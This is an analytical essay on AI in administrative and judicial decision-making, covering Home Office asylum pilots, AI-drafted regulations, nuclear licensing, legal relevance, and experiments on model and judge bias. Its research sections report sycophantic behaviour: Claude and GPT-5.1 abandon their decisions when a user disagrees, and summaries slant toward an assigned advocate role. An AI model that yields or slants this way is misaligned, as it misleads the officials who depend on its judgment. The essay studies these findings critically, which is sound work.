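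Specialists checked all the summaries before decision-makers saw them, and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. The 23-minute saving therefore comes from summaries that passed this check. Someone has to read the interview to find what a summary leaves out. If that takes a specialist more than 23 minutes, the check takes more staff time than the summary saves.

The Home Office concludes that neither tool affected the quality of decisions. Its assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions were sound, but the evaluation does not give the sample size or the proportions. A small sample could easily miss a harmful effect. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, though the Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

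The evidence on over-reliance is weaker. The evaluators interviewed 11 users of the summaries, and none thought a summary had influenced their decision. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine also believed that a warning alone would not be enough, so people's own accounts are a poor test. The Home Office could instead give decision-makers mock cases with known errors in the summaries and count how many of the errors they catch.

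Only 26 people answered the evaluation's survey about the summary tool, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six people, and the 42% who thought the summaries contained the right amount of information were about 11. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. The policy search tool does give references, and its users must open the full policy document before they decide.

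*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Open Rights Group, warns that models trained largely on English and Western text may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. The pilots were too small to show whether this happens. Open Rights Group says they used ChatGPT-4, so the 9% error rate is a poor guide to current models. The Home Office does not appear to have published a newer error rate.

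Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records that a Home Office minister repeated both time savings to Parliament in March 2026. According to another written answer on the same site, the ministry had not yet put the summary tool into operational use. Open Rights Group reports that the policy search is already available to all asylum decision-makers.

### Drafting regulations

Agencies also write general rules, and an error in a rule can affect everyone it covers. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, according to ProPublica, which reviewed department records and interviewed six employees.

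In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation, one employee recalled. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later set a goal of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to meeting notes, he also said, "We want good enough."

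The demonstration did not show that Gemini could do this. It produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, as one employee remembered, seemed to lack the text that would become law. An employee also recalled the presenter describing most of the preamble, where an agency explains why it proposes a rule, as "word salad". US law requires rules to rest on reasoned decision-making, but a fluent explanation that AI adds afterwards may have little to do with why officials chose the rule.

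Employees would be expected to catch the mistakes, but the department has lost more than 100 attorneys since January 2025. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that agencies should try the tools "with a lot of skepticism". The only real use ProPublica identified was a draft aviation rule, unpublished at the time, that one employee said the department had written with AI. Two administration technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing.

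### When applicants also write with AI

Applicants can use AI to write the documents that an agency will review. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test in which Everstar's tool Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day. The department says a team would typically need four to six weeks.

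Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) makes clear that the result was one chapter, not a full application. Gordian retrieved passages from the safety documents, federal regulations and the NRC's document library. Experts had written the instructions for each step, including rules on citing sources. One expert then reviewed the chapter and judged it consistent with a "Revision 0" document (a first version). The four to six weeks are an estimate for typical work, since no human team wrote the same chapter for comparison. Neither account gives the time the expert spent checking.

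The department reported that Gordian identified missing information, which would be useful to both applicants and regulators. But a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed refinement in distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A plant normally runs within its operating range and must not exceed its safety limits. If an application includes a safety limit in the operating range, the plant could appear to be permitted to run at that limit, with no margin.

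An NRC reviewer might catch an error made by the applicant's AI tool, but her own tool might make the same mistake. Suppose the applicant's tool gets 20 out of 1,000 values wrong. If the agency's tool catches 90% of those errors, two remain. If it has the same weakness and catches only 30%, 14 remain, and the reviewer sees matching results from both tools for those values. These figures are invented, and the Energy Department's test did not measure the effect of shared weaknesses because it covered only the writing.

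Gordian and SimplifAI could both repeat an error in an old NRC file, even if they use different models, because Gordian drew on the NRC's document library and SimplifAI answers from NRC documents. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets applicants reuse analysis and test data from Energy Department reactor projects. The NRC insists that it will still evaluate safety independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. However, Nieh told senators in May that the agency would not recreate the department's fuel experiments. If the original analysis is wrong, AI could copy the mistake into the application, and a review that checks only whether the application matches the analysis would not find it.

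Checking a submission with AI before filing may also make the agency's own AI check less useful. The Energy Department's team plans a "reviewing agent" to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and Skadden suggests that drug companies run submissions through AI before they file. This should remove many errors, but those that remain will tend to be the ones AI misses, so a clean result from the agency's tool would be weaker evidence that the submission is sound.

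In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions between applicants and the NRC raised no issue that blocked progress. He proposes that AI agents handle these exchanges and that staff keep a formal process for the rest. He projects that a review would take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for NuScale's reactor design around 2020.

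The 95% figure comes from looking back at completed exchanges. Reviewers often learn that a problem is harmless only by asking about it, so a person or tool would have to judge in advance which questions are safe to leave to the agents. An agency could test this on closed applications by giving the agents only the original questions and counting how many of the serious ones they treat as routine.

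## What decides whether a fact is relevant to a decision?

Separating the serious questions about a reactor from the routine ones requires judging relevance, as does choosing what goes into a summary. In law, a fact is relevant if it bears on something the decision-maker has to decide, which depends on the legal test and its purpose. A long document can therefore be irrelevant even if it is about the same subject as the case, and a case can be settled by a single line about something else.

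### Evidence that changes a probability

US federal courts use the two-part definition in the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011). Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable, and if that fact matters to the outcome. Let *F* be the fact, *E* the new evidence and *K* everything else the court knows. The first part then requires that

$$P(F \mid E, K) \neq P(F \mid K)$$

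Suppose a man is on trial for a shooting, and evidence that he bought a revolver shortly beforehand raises the probability that he fired the shot from 10% to 12%. The evidence is relevant, although it falls far short of proof. The committee that drafted the rule made this point by quoting an older textbook: "A brick is not a wall." The committee also said that relevance is a relation between an item and the matter to be proved, not a property of the item. The same evidence would be irrelevant in a dispute over the man's unpaid rent.

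The *K* in the formula matters because one fact can make another relevant. In the committee's example, a party uses a spoken statement to prove that someone had notice, but the statement proves nothing unless that person heard it. The evidence that the person heard it may be 200 pages away, and a system that scores each passage separately might rate both passages as trivial.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value. For example, a judge might exclude a gruesome photograph of an injury that nobody disputes. An adviser that passes on every relevant fact has therefore done only part of the selection.

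### Matters that must, may or must not count

Officials who exercise a power under a statute also have to know which considerations count. In its 2020 judgment on a third runway at Heathrow, the UK Supreme Court adopted a division into considerations the statute requires, those it forbids and those it leaves to the decision-maker. For example, a law on emergency housing might require an officer to consider an applicant's health, forbid her to consider his nationality, and let her decide whether his volunteer work counts. She does not have to consider every matter that might conceivably be relevant, but she must consider an optional one if it is so obviously material that ignoring it would be irrational.

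Statutes often don't say which matters a decision-maker must consider, so courts infer them from the statute's subject matter, scope and purpose. The High Court of Australia did this in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (Wentworth, 1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory for the benefit of its traditional Aboriginal owners. The mining company Peko-Wallsend had discovered a rich uranium deposit on part of that land, but its vague evidence had led the commissioner to think the deposit was elsewhere. Peko then told the government the true location. The minister changed twice before the decision was made, and the new minister approved the grant based on a departmental summary that mentioned neither the deposit nor Peko's letters.

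The statute did not expressly require the minister to consider harm to mining companies. But it required the commissioner to comment on any harm a grant might cause, and the court inferred that the minister had to consider those comments. He therefore also had to consider information that corrected them, and the court unanimously ruled against him. According to a passage of the judgment quoted in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, an online case summary, a minister cannot read every paper himself and may rely on a summary that omits trivial facts. But his decision is unlawful if he relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he had to consider.

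One of the judges, Brennan, thought the minister could have refused to consider Peko's letters, because the company had given no adequate reason for withholding the location earlier. But the minister had to make that choice, and he never did, because he did not know about the letters. The court drew a similar distinction in the Heathrow case. Campaigners said the government had ignored the Paris climate agreement, but the court found that the responsible minister had considered it and decided, on expert advice, that British climate law already covered it well enough. The court left open whether the decision would have been lawful if he had not considered the agreement at all.

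An official can also overlook an option. The US road safety agency once required new cars to protect their occupants automatically, with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to use the belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these permanently. The agency dropped the requirement, reasoning that it would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives. An appeals court found that the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. The US Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately justified its decision. Justice White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* that a rule is normally unlawful if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

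Sometimes deciding what is relevant requires a value judgment. In 2020, the Federal Court of Australia decided a case about Aboriginal heritage areas threatened by a proposed mine. The statute required the minister to consider any other matters she thought relevant, and she thought these could include social and economic interests. Searching the file could not establish whether a mine's economic benefits should count against the loss of a heritage site.

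### Where an AI adviser settles relevance

Much of this selection happens before the decision-maker reads the AI's output. In an invented case, a regulator suspects that a care home had too few staff at night in March. The officer deciding whether to fine the home has a 55-page file and an AI tool that retrieves four pages and summarises them.

Which facts are relevant depends first on the question the regulator asks. Suppose she types, "Did the home have enough night staff in March?" This is narrower than whether the home broke its licence, which is itself narrower than whether it deserves a fine. In the road safety case, airbags were irrelevant to whether the belts that manufacturers planned would protect more people, but central to how the rule could save lives. An AI memo could answer a question perfectly even if the question was misdirected, as it was in *Williams v Minister for the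 Environment and Heritage* (2003). There, the Federal Court of Australia set aside a minister's decision on a proposed mine beside a lake. The decision had concentrated on the wider area instead of the land where the mine would go, which contained archaeological relics.

The next filter is the set of documents. The tool can search only what someone has uploaded or connected to it, so if a crucial letter is in a colleague's mailbox, no later step can recover it. In the care home case the letter is in the file, on page 47. The tool scores each page for similarity to the question and ranks them:

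| Rank | Page | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Condition 6 of the licence: at least three staff on duty every night | 0.84 |
| 2 | 31 | March rota, with two staff on 11 nights | 0.81 |
| 3 | 33 | Inspector's report of a night visit in March | 0.79 |
| 4 | 8 | Complaint from a resident's daughter about night staff | 0.76 |
| 5 | 47 | Regulator's letter suspending condition 6 until 30 April while one wing is closed | 0.74 |

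Page 47 decides the case because it shows that condition 6 did not apply in March, so the home did not break it. The complaint ranks higher because it uses the words of the question, while the letter mentions only "condition 6" and the closed wing. But the complaint adds little to what the rota already proves.

The model receives the first four pages. According to its summary, the licence requires three night staff and the home had only two on 11 nights, so the home broke its licence. The officer opens every cited page and finds that the summary reports it correctly.

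She can't tell from the summary that page 47 was left out, because the summary depends only on her question and those four pages. If someone removed page 47 from the file and ran the tool again, the model would receive the same input.

Retrieving five pages would have been enough here, but in another file the decisive page might rank ninth. A better tool might find the condition's number on page 12 and then search for "condition 6". Many current models can also read all 55 pages at once, which removes the retrieval problem for a file of this size, but not for one of 50,000 pages.

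A model that reads the whole file still has to compress it, and a one-page summary of 55 pages discards about 98% of the text. The summary might reduce the letter to "the regulator has corresponded with the home about condition 6", which is accurate but useless. The legal standard does not require every detail. Brennan's test in the uranium case was whether a fact is so important that, without it, nobody could say the decision-maker had properly considered the matter. The suspension plainly meets that test if the matter is whether to fine the home, but it doesn't if the matter is how many staff were on duty, as the officer's question implied.

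The Australian and British judgments both leave the weight of a consideration largely to the decision-maker, but the order and emphasis of a summary can suggest that weight before she has thought about it. If the summary spends three paragraphs on the rota and mentions the suspension only in its final line, that placement suggests that the suspension is minor.

### What the file does not contain

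Some relevant facts are missing from the tool's data. A risk score cannot reflect a defendant's remorse or, in an example from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a gang tattoo. A judge may notice both at a hearing, but the defendant's demeanour may also mislead her, so seeing him in person could improve or worsen her prediction.

The same is true of site visits. An inspector at the care home may notice that call bells go unanswered, or she may come to dislike a rude manager. The tool can use the unanswered bells if she records them, but she will record only what she already thinks matters. She has therefore made part of the judgment about relevance before the tool receives any information.

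Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down, for instance that one care home lists its agency nurses in a separate book. In the uranium case, Brennan relied on an English judgment that treats the collective knowledge of a department's officials as the minister's own. An AI tool has only the part of that knowledge someone has recorded and made available to it.

The law may also have changed. Suppose parliament exempts care homes with fewer than ten residents from the staffing rule. The number of residents was only background information before, but it can now decide a case. A model trained before the change, or a tool that searches an old copy of the rules, may leave the number out. In the uranium case, Justice Mason said that nearly every statute implies a duty to decide on the most current material available. He was talking about facts, but an adviser with outdated law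 will also select the wrong facts.

### Judgment or skill?

Philosophers have long asked how any system could know what to ignore, which they call the frame problem. They borrowed the name from a narrower puzzle in logic-based AI, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* considers more or less solved. The wider problem is how to act on what is relevant without first examining everything that is not. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the newly exposed surface matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for each context, but the robot would then need further rules to pick out the features relevant to recognising which context it is in.

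Fast search does not settle which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but this does not explain how anyone would work out that the two mattered. In the care home case, "condition 6" is easy to find once somebody thinks to search for it.

The original argument was about systems that reason from stored sentences, whereas language models learn patterns from text. Some philosophers think the problem arises for learned networks too, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the problem to current models in plain language. The philosophical argument alone cannot show that these models fail, but it helps explain why a longer list of rules might not be enough.

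One position is that open-ended decisions need a responsible person to judge what is relevant. The North Dakota Courts' *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2014) supports this in a note that says strict legal standards cannot meaningfully govern relevance, which is best left to the trial court's wide discretion. The federal committee likewise observed that an enormous number of cases fit no set pattern. On this view, AI might work through a fixed statutory checklist, but when a statute lets an official choose which facts are relevant, that choice is part of the power it gives her, and she has to answer for it, which a model cannot do.

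The opposing view is that recognising relevance is a skill that people learn and that a model could learn too. A comment in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 401. Definition of "Relevant Evidence"* describes relevance as essentially a test of logic and probative value. The federal committee wrote that relevance depends on principles drawn from experience or science, and a model might learn many of these from past cases. People are not reliable at judging relevance either. Officials wrote the summary that left out the uranium deposit, and others overlooked airbags. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that human mistakes do not explain where to draw the line between what to consider and what to ignore. That is a fair point about theory, but courts let judges draw the line without such an explanation, so the lack of one is a weak reason to rule out a model that draws it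 well.

The strongest argument for human judgment is that officials have the authority to decide. Even a model that found every exception in every file would have no power to decide that a mine's economic benefits outweigh a heritage site. The argument that people are better at finding relevant facts is weaker, because neither the legal tests nor the frame problem shows that a model must be worse than a busy official at finding the fact on page 47. But authority is of little use if the decision-maker never sees that fact. The minister in the uranium case was free to give the harm to Peko little or no weight once he had considered it, but the summary he received did not mention the deposit.

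## How well do current models pick out what matters?

Researchers can test whether a language model uses the right facts by changing one fact and keeping the rest of the case the same. If the fact should count, the model's decisions should change with it. If it should not count, they should stay the same. For a fact *x*, the effect is

$$\Delta_x = P(\text{uphold} \mid x) - P(\text{uphold} \mid \text{not } x)$$

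Suppose a model upholds a conviction in 90% of runs when precedent supports it and in 20% when precedent opposes it. The effect of precedent is the difference between the two rates, 0.70. If the model upholds 55% of convictions whether or not the defendant seems likeable, the effect of sympathy is zero. A test like this measures whether a model uses a fact that a researcher gives it. Finding the decisive letter in a long file is a different skill, which researchers have tested much less.

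### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and to law students. The facts came from a real prosecution at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

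Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students responded in much the same way, while the judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. The size of the effect on judges is uncertain, because only about eight judges decided each version if each judge decided only one. Posner and Saran also tried prompts meant to make the model behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

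GPT-4o did better than the judges by the legal definition of relevance. An appeal court decides whether the lower court got the law right, and a defendant's likeability does not make a legal error more or less probable. But Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was the worse judge. They argue, in passages that US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton has quoted, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, and that few people think students are better judges than professionals.

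Neither argument is decisive. Professionals may be better than students at most of a judge's work and still be worse at ignoring sympathy. And the power to depart from a rule is valuable only if judges use it for good reasons. A judge who relaxes a rule because it would punish someone for a harmless act can state her reason and apply it to the next defendant, but if she relaxes it because the file describes this defendant kindly, she will treat the next one differently for the same crime. We can't tell from the experiment which kind of reason the judges had, because it had no independent measure of a good outcome.

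Newer models show the same pattern. In a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a claim by a passenger injured in a car accident. They varied the parties' sympathy, the location of the accident, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. Under a rule, the law of the place where the accident happened might apply, while a standard might favor the place with the closest connection to the dispute, which requires deciding which connections matter. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 was right every time.

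Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the human judges were inconsistent on this question and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Passages of the paper quoted on Hacker News say that judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference could be due to chance. They add that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it allows. The researchers could mark answers under a standard as right or wrong only by assuming that it had one correct answer, so GPT-5's perfect score is more impressive for the rule.

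### When the law leaves the choice open

Different models can disagree sharply about what should count. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and money can fully compensate the other party. When users did not identify themselves as lawyers, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The facts were the same, so the models probably differ on whether a promise is itself a reason to perform. An official who consults only one of them would see a consistent answer and no sign that another model would disagree.

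Many statutes set a standard of "reasonable" conduct, which leaves the relevant considerations open. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models and 500 people. The questions included how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take and how many weeks a person should have to wait for a criminal trial. About half of the people gave a reasonable quantity, and the rest gave an ideal one.

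The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less. They also tended to favour the government and companies, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues describe these differences as suggestive and call for more research. Because the questions gave almost no circumstances, they show a model's default answer but not whether it would, for example, allow more time for a traffic stop if the driver had no licence.

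### Victims and prestige

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested details that tend to sway people. Five models (two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) read short invented cases that differed in one detail. Liu ran each version until a model had given ten usable answers or had made 30 attempts, and compared the averages with earlier experiments on people:

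| Detail | What the model judged | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | The student's moral character, out of 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| The defendant is a prestigious company | Damages for discrimination | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| An embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Prison sentence | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
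| An expert witness is from Ohio State instead of Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the last two cases. Compared with people, the models treated victims more generously and gave less weight to an expert's university. But some of these details may be relevant. A doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist does, and a court may consider a company's wealth when it sets punitive damages. The experiment measures whether a detail changed a model's answer, and someone who knows the law has to decide whether it should have.

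The averages are also sensitive to single large awards. Gemini awarded an average of $24.3 million against the ordinary company and $74.5 million against the prestigious one, and its largest award was $325 million. If each average covers ten runs, that award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one total only $243 million. Without it, the average against the prestigious company falls to about $47 million, which is about 1.9 times the ordinary company's average instead of about 3 times.

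The model's ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, a spread far larger than any effect of the expert's university. An official who asks the model once sees only one answer from that range.

Liu also found that no model rated a sexual assault victim lower for having at first consented, whereas people do. This result is weaker than it looks, because only the two versions of ChatGPT rated victims both with and without earlier consent. Both gave an average of 9.0, the top of the scale, in each case, so a small difference would not have shown up.

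### Does the better advocate win?

Courts hear argument because a judge may learn something from it, so a good judge must be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend on which side has the more skilful lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on the advocate. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. 20 AI judges (models at various settings) then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and chose a winner.

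The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the advocate made no difference. For a pair of advocates that won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials, they define persuadability as

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, *p* is 0.25. The average *p* across all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the AI judge, so the stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won 63% to more than 90% of the time.

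Part of this effect seems to come from better legal points. Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocate models each argue against itself, and gave one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with between 51% and 68% of trials, though only one of the eight results was clear by itself. Two law graduates also compared the arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers would not value. However, the graduates are an unreliable standard because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

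Suttle concludes that we can't treat AI models as "objective analysts of law or facts", according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. He also warns that a persuadable judge gives an advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate. Both points seem right, but the experiment did not test human judges, who might also favour the better advocate. It used only hard cases, in which good arguments ought to matter most.

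The order of the arguments has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the AI judge. They attribute this largely to the order, but some of the changes may be random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. If it gives its usual answer with probability *q*, two runs will differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). When it had no arguments to read, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so up to about 15% of repeated runs could differ by chance, which is more than the 11% of its results that changed when the order was reversed. The effect is clearer for one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Up to about 6% of its repeated runs could differ by chance, but reversing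 the order changed 18% of its results.

An AI judge can also look independent because it fails to tell a strong argument from a weak one. The smallest version of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, was the least persuadable by the researchers' measure. But it also changed its answer in 58% of trials when the order changed, and it abandoned its original decision 82% of the time when it read an argument for only one side.

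The researchers also tested how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% or 18% of cases, depending on its settings, after reading an argument for the side it had rejected. Claude changed its decision in 55% or 66% of cases when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often in that situation. A judge who tests Claude's answer by arguing against it may therefore get Claude to change the answer without having found a flaw in it.

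### Summaries that depend on the reader's role

The intended reader also affects what a model includes in a summary. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal. Each model summarised every decision four times: with no assigned role, as a judge, and as the lawyer for each side.

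Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer of the court's facts than neutral summaries did, though they were no shorter. On average, o1 wrote 670 words for a defence lawyer and 337 when no role was specified.

The researchers measured bias as the share of favourable facts that a summary included minus the share of unfavourable ones. For example, if a decision contains ten facts that help the defendant and ten that hurt him, and the summary includes six of the helpful facts and five of the harmful ones, the score is 0.10. The defence summaries averaged 0.01 or 0.04, depending on which model did the scoring, while summaries with no role averaged about 0.05. By this measure, the defence summaries leaned towards the defendant no more than those with no role did.

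But people with Swiss legal training saw an obvious slant. In a sample of five criminal cases, they judged that all of o1's summaries for the defence favoured the defence, while fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors did. The slant therefore seems to come more from the arguments and wording than from the balance of facts, so a reader could miss it even after checking each fact against the original.

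Much of this happened because Cho and colleagues told the model to present arguments that supported the defence and to rebut the other side's. They worry that models will also infer a user's role from earlier conversations, but their experiment did not test that. A more immediate risk for an agency is the standing instructions in its own tools. If enforcement staff write them, every summary could present the file from the enforcement side, including those for the official who is supposed to decide impartially.

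### On topic but wrong

An answer can address the question directly and still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. The models had no access to the internet or documents. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On questions that required a written answer, no model averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer.

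Other language models rated each written answer for correctness and for how directly it addressed the question. Across 11,055 answers, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Knowing that an answer was on topic was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it was correct.

Manrique and colleagues call the second rating "relevancy", but it measures whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is legally relevant. An answer about the right statute can be entirely on topic and still leave out the exception that decides the case. The 0.08 figure is a reason not to trust an answer just because it sounds responsive, but it does not measure how often models overlook a material fact.

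Some of the questions come closer to testing legal relevance. The models averaged 0.32 on identifying the central legal problem and 0.31 on identifying its main legal basis, compared with 0.51 on explaining the difference between two legal concepts. But they had to answer from memory, so a low score may mean only that a model did not know the ruling. The models scored lowest on exact facts, such as which judge had decided a case. A retrieval system could supply many of these facts, but it is unclear whether models would then identify the central problem correctly.

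A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3% on the multiple-choice questions, worse than the best model alone. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An official who sees three models agree should therefore not treat their answers as three independent opinions.

### How well do people do?

People also give relevant facts the wrong weight. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) found that bail judges gave too much weight to the current charge. For example, a judge who concentrates on the charge might release a man accused of shoplifting who has missed court six times, and detain a man who faces a serious charge but has never missed a hearing.

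Judges often decide a legal test with many factors on just two of them, even when their written reasons discuss eight. This does little harm if the other six usually support the same result, but it harms a party whose case depends on one of those six.

Posner said in his lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. A model can easily write a paragraph on each of the eight factors, which would look more thorough but may not show which factors affected its answer. A court could check by changing one factor at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. It could also give the altered cases to its judges, because comparing the model with them would be fairer than comparing it with an ideal judge.

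### Which judgments can a model handle?

The evidence differs by task:

| Task | Performance of recent models | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a clear rule to stated facts | Strong, and more consistent than judges | A few short cases |
| Ignoring sympathy for a party | Better than judges | Mostly OpenAI models |
| Ignoring status, the order of arguments and a user's disagreement | Uneven, with large differences between models | Few direct comparisons with judges |
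| Choosing what counts under an open standard | Often consistent within a model, but models disagree | No agreed right answer |
| Recalling the governing law from memory | Unreliable, especially for exact citations | Models had no access to sources |
| Finding the decisive fact in a long file | Untested in these experiments | No long files or technical submissions |

The last task matters most for officials who rely on summaries. The Swiss decisions averaged about 2,900 words in criminal cases and 4,100 in private disputes, so they were much shorter than many of the files officials handle. The Swiss court had also done much of the selection already, since a judgment records the facts the parties accepted or proved, while a raw file still contains everything else. The most recent models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can read far longer documents than these, but that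 doesn't show they would recognise a single letter in the file that changes the outcome.

A court or agency could test this on closed files in which one document is known to have decided the case, such as the letter suspending the care home's staffing condition. It would ask the tool to summarize each file, then count how many summaries mention the document and explain its effect. For a reactor application, the document might be a report that a valve had failed under the proposed operating conditions. Engineers who know the plant would have to choose it, because a failure that looks minor on paper may matter for safety.

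## Do judges and officials defer too much to scores and recommendations?

Judges often override risk scores, and seeing a score changes only a small share of their decisions. Most of the evidence therefore contradicts the common worry that officials will simply do what a score recommends. There is more reason to worry that judges override scores unevenly, because some studies find that they are more likely to reject a favourable score when the defendant is Black.

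### The Wisconsin field trial

The most informative study is a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to set cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, the nine-factor risk score. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), this made the assignment essentially random.

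In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer also described the person's job, family and time in the community. In the cases with the PSA, the judge also saw separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime, and a non-binding overall recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

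Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The PSA produced a recommendation in every case, whether or not the judge saw it, so they could compare decisions with recommendations in both groups:

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
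| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose release, score recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The 75.5% agreement rate overstates how much judges relied on the score, because judges who had not seen the recommendation chose the same result 69.9% of the time. The score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the score followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is the figure for judges who had not seen it.

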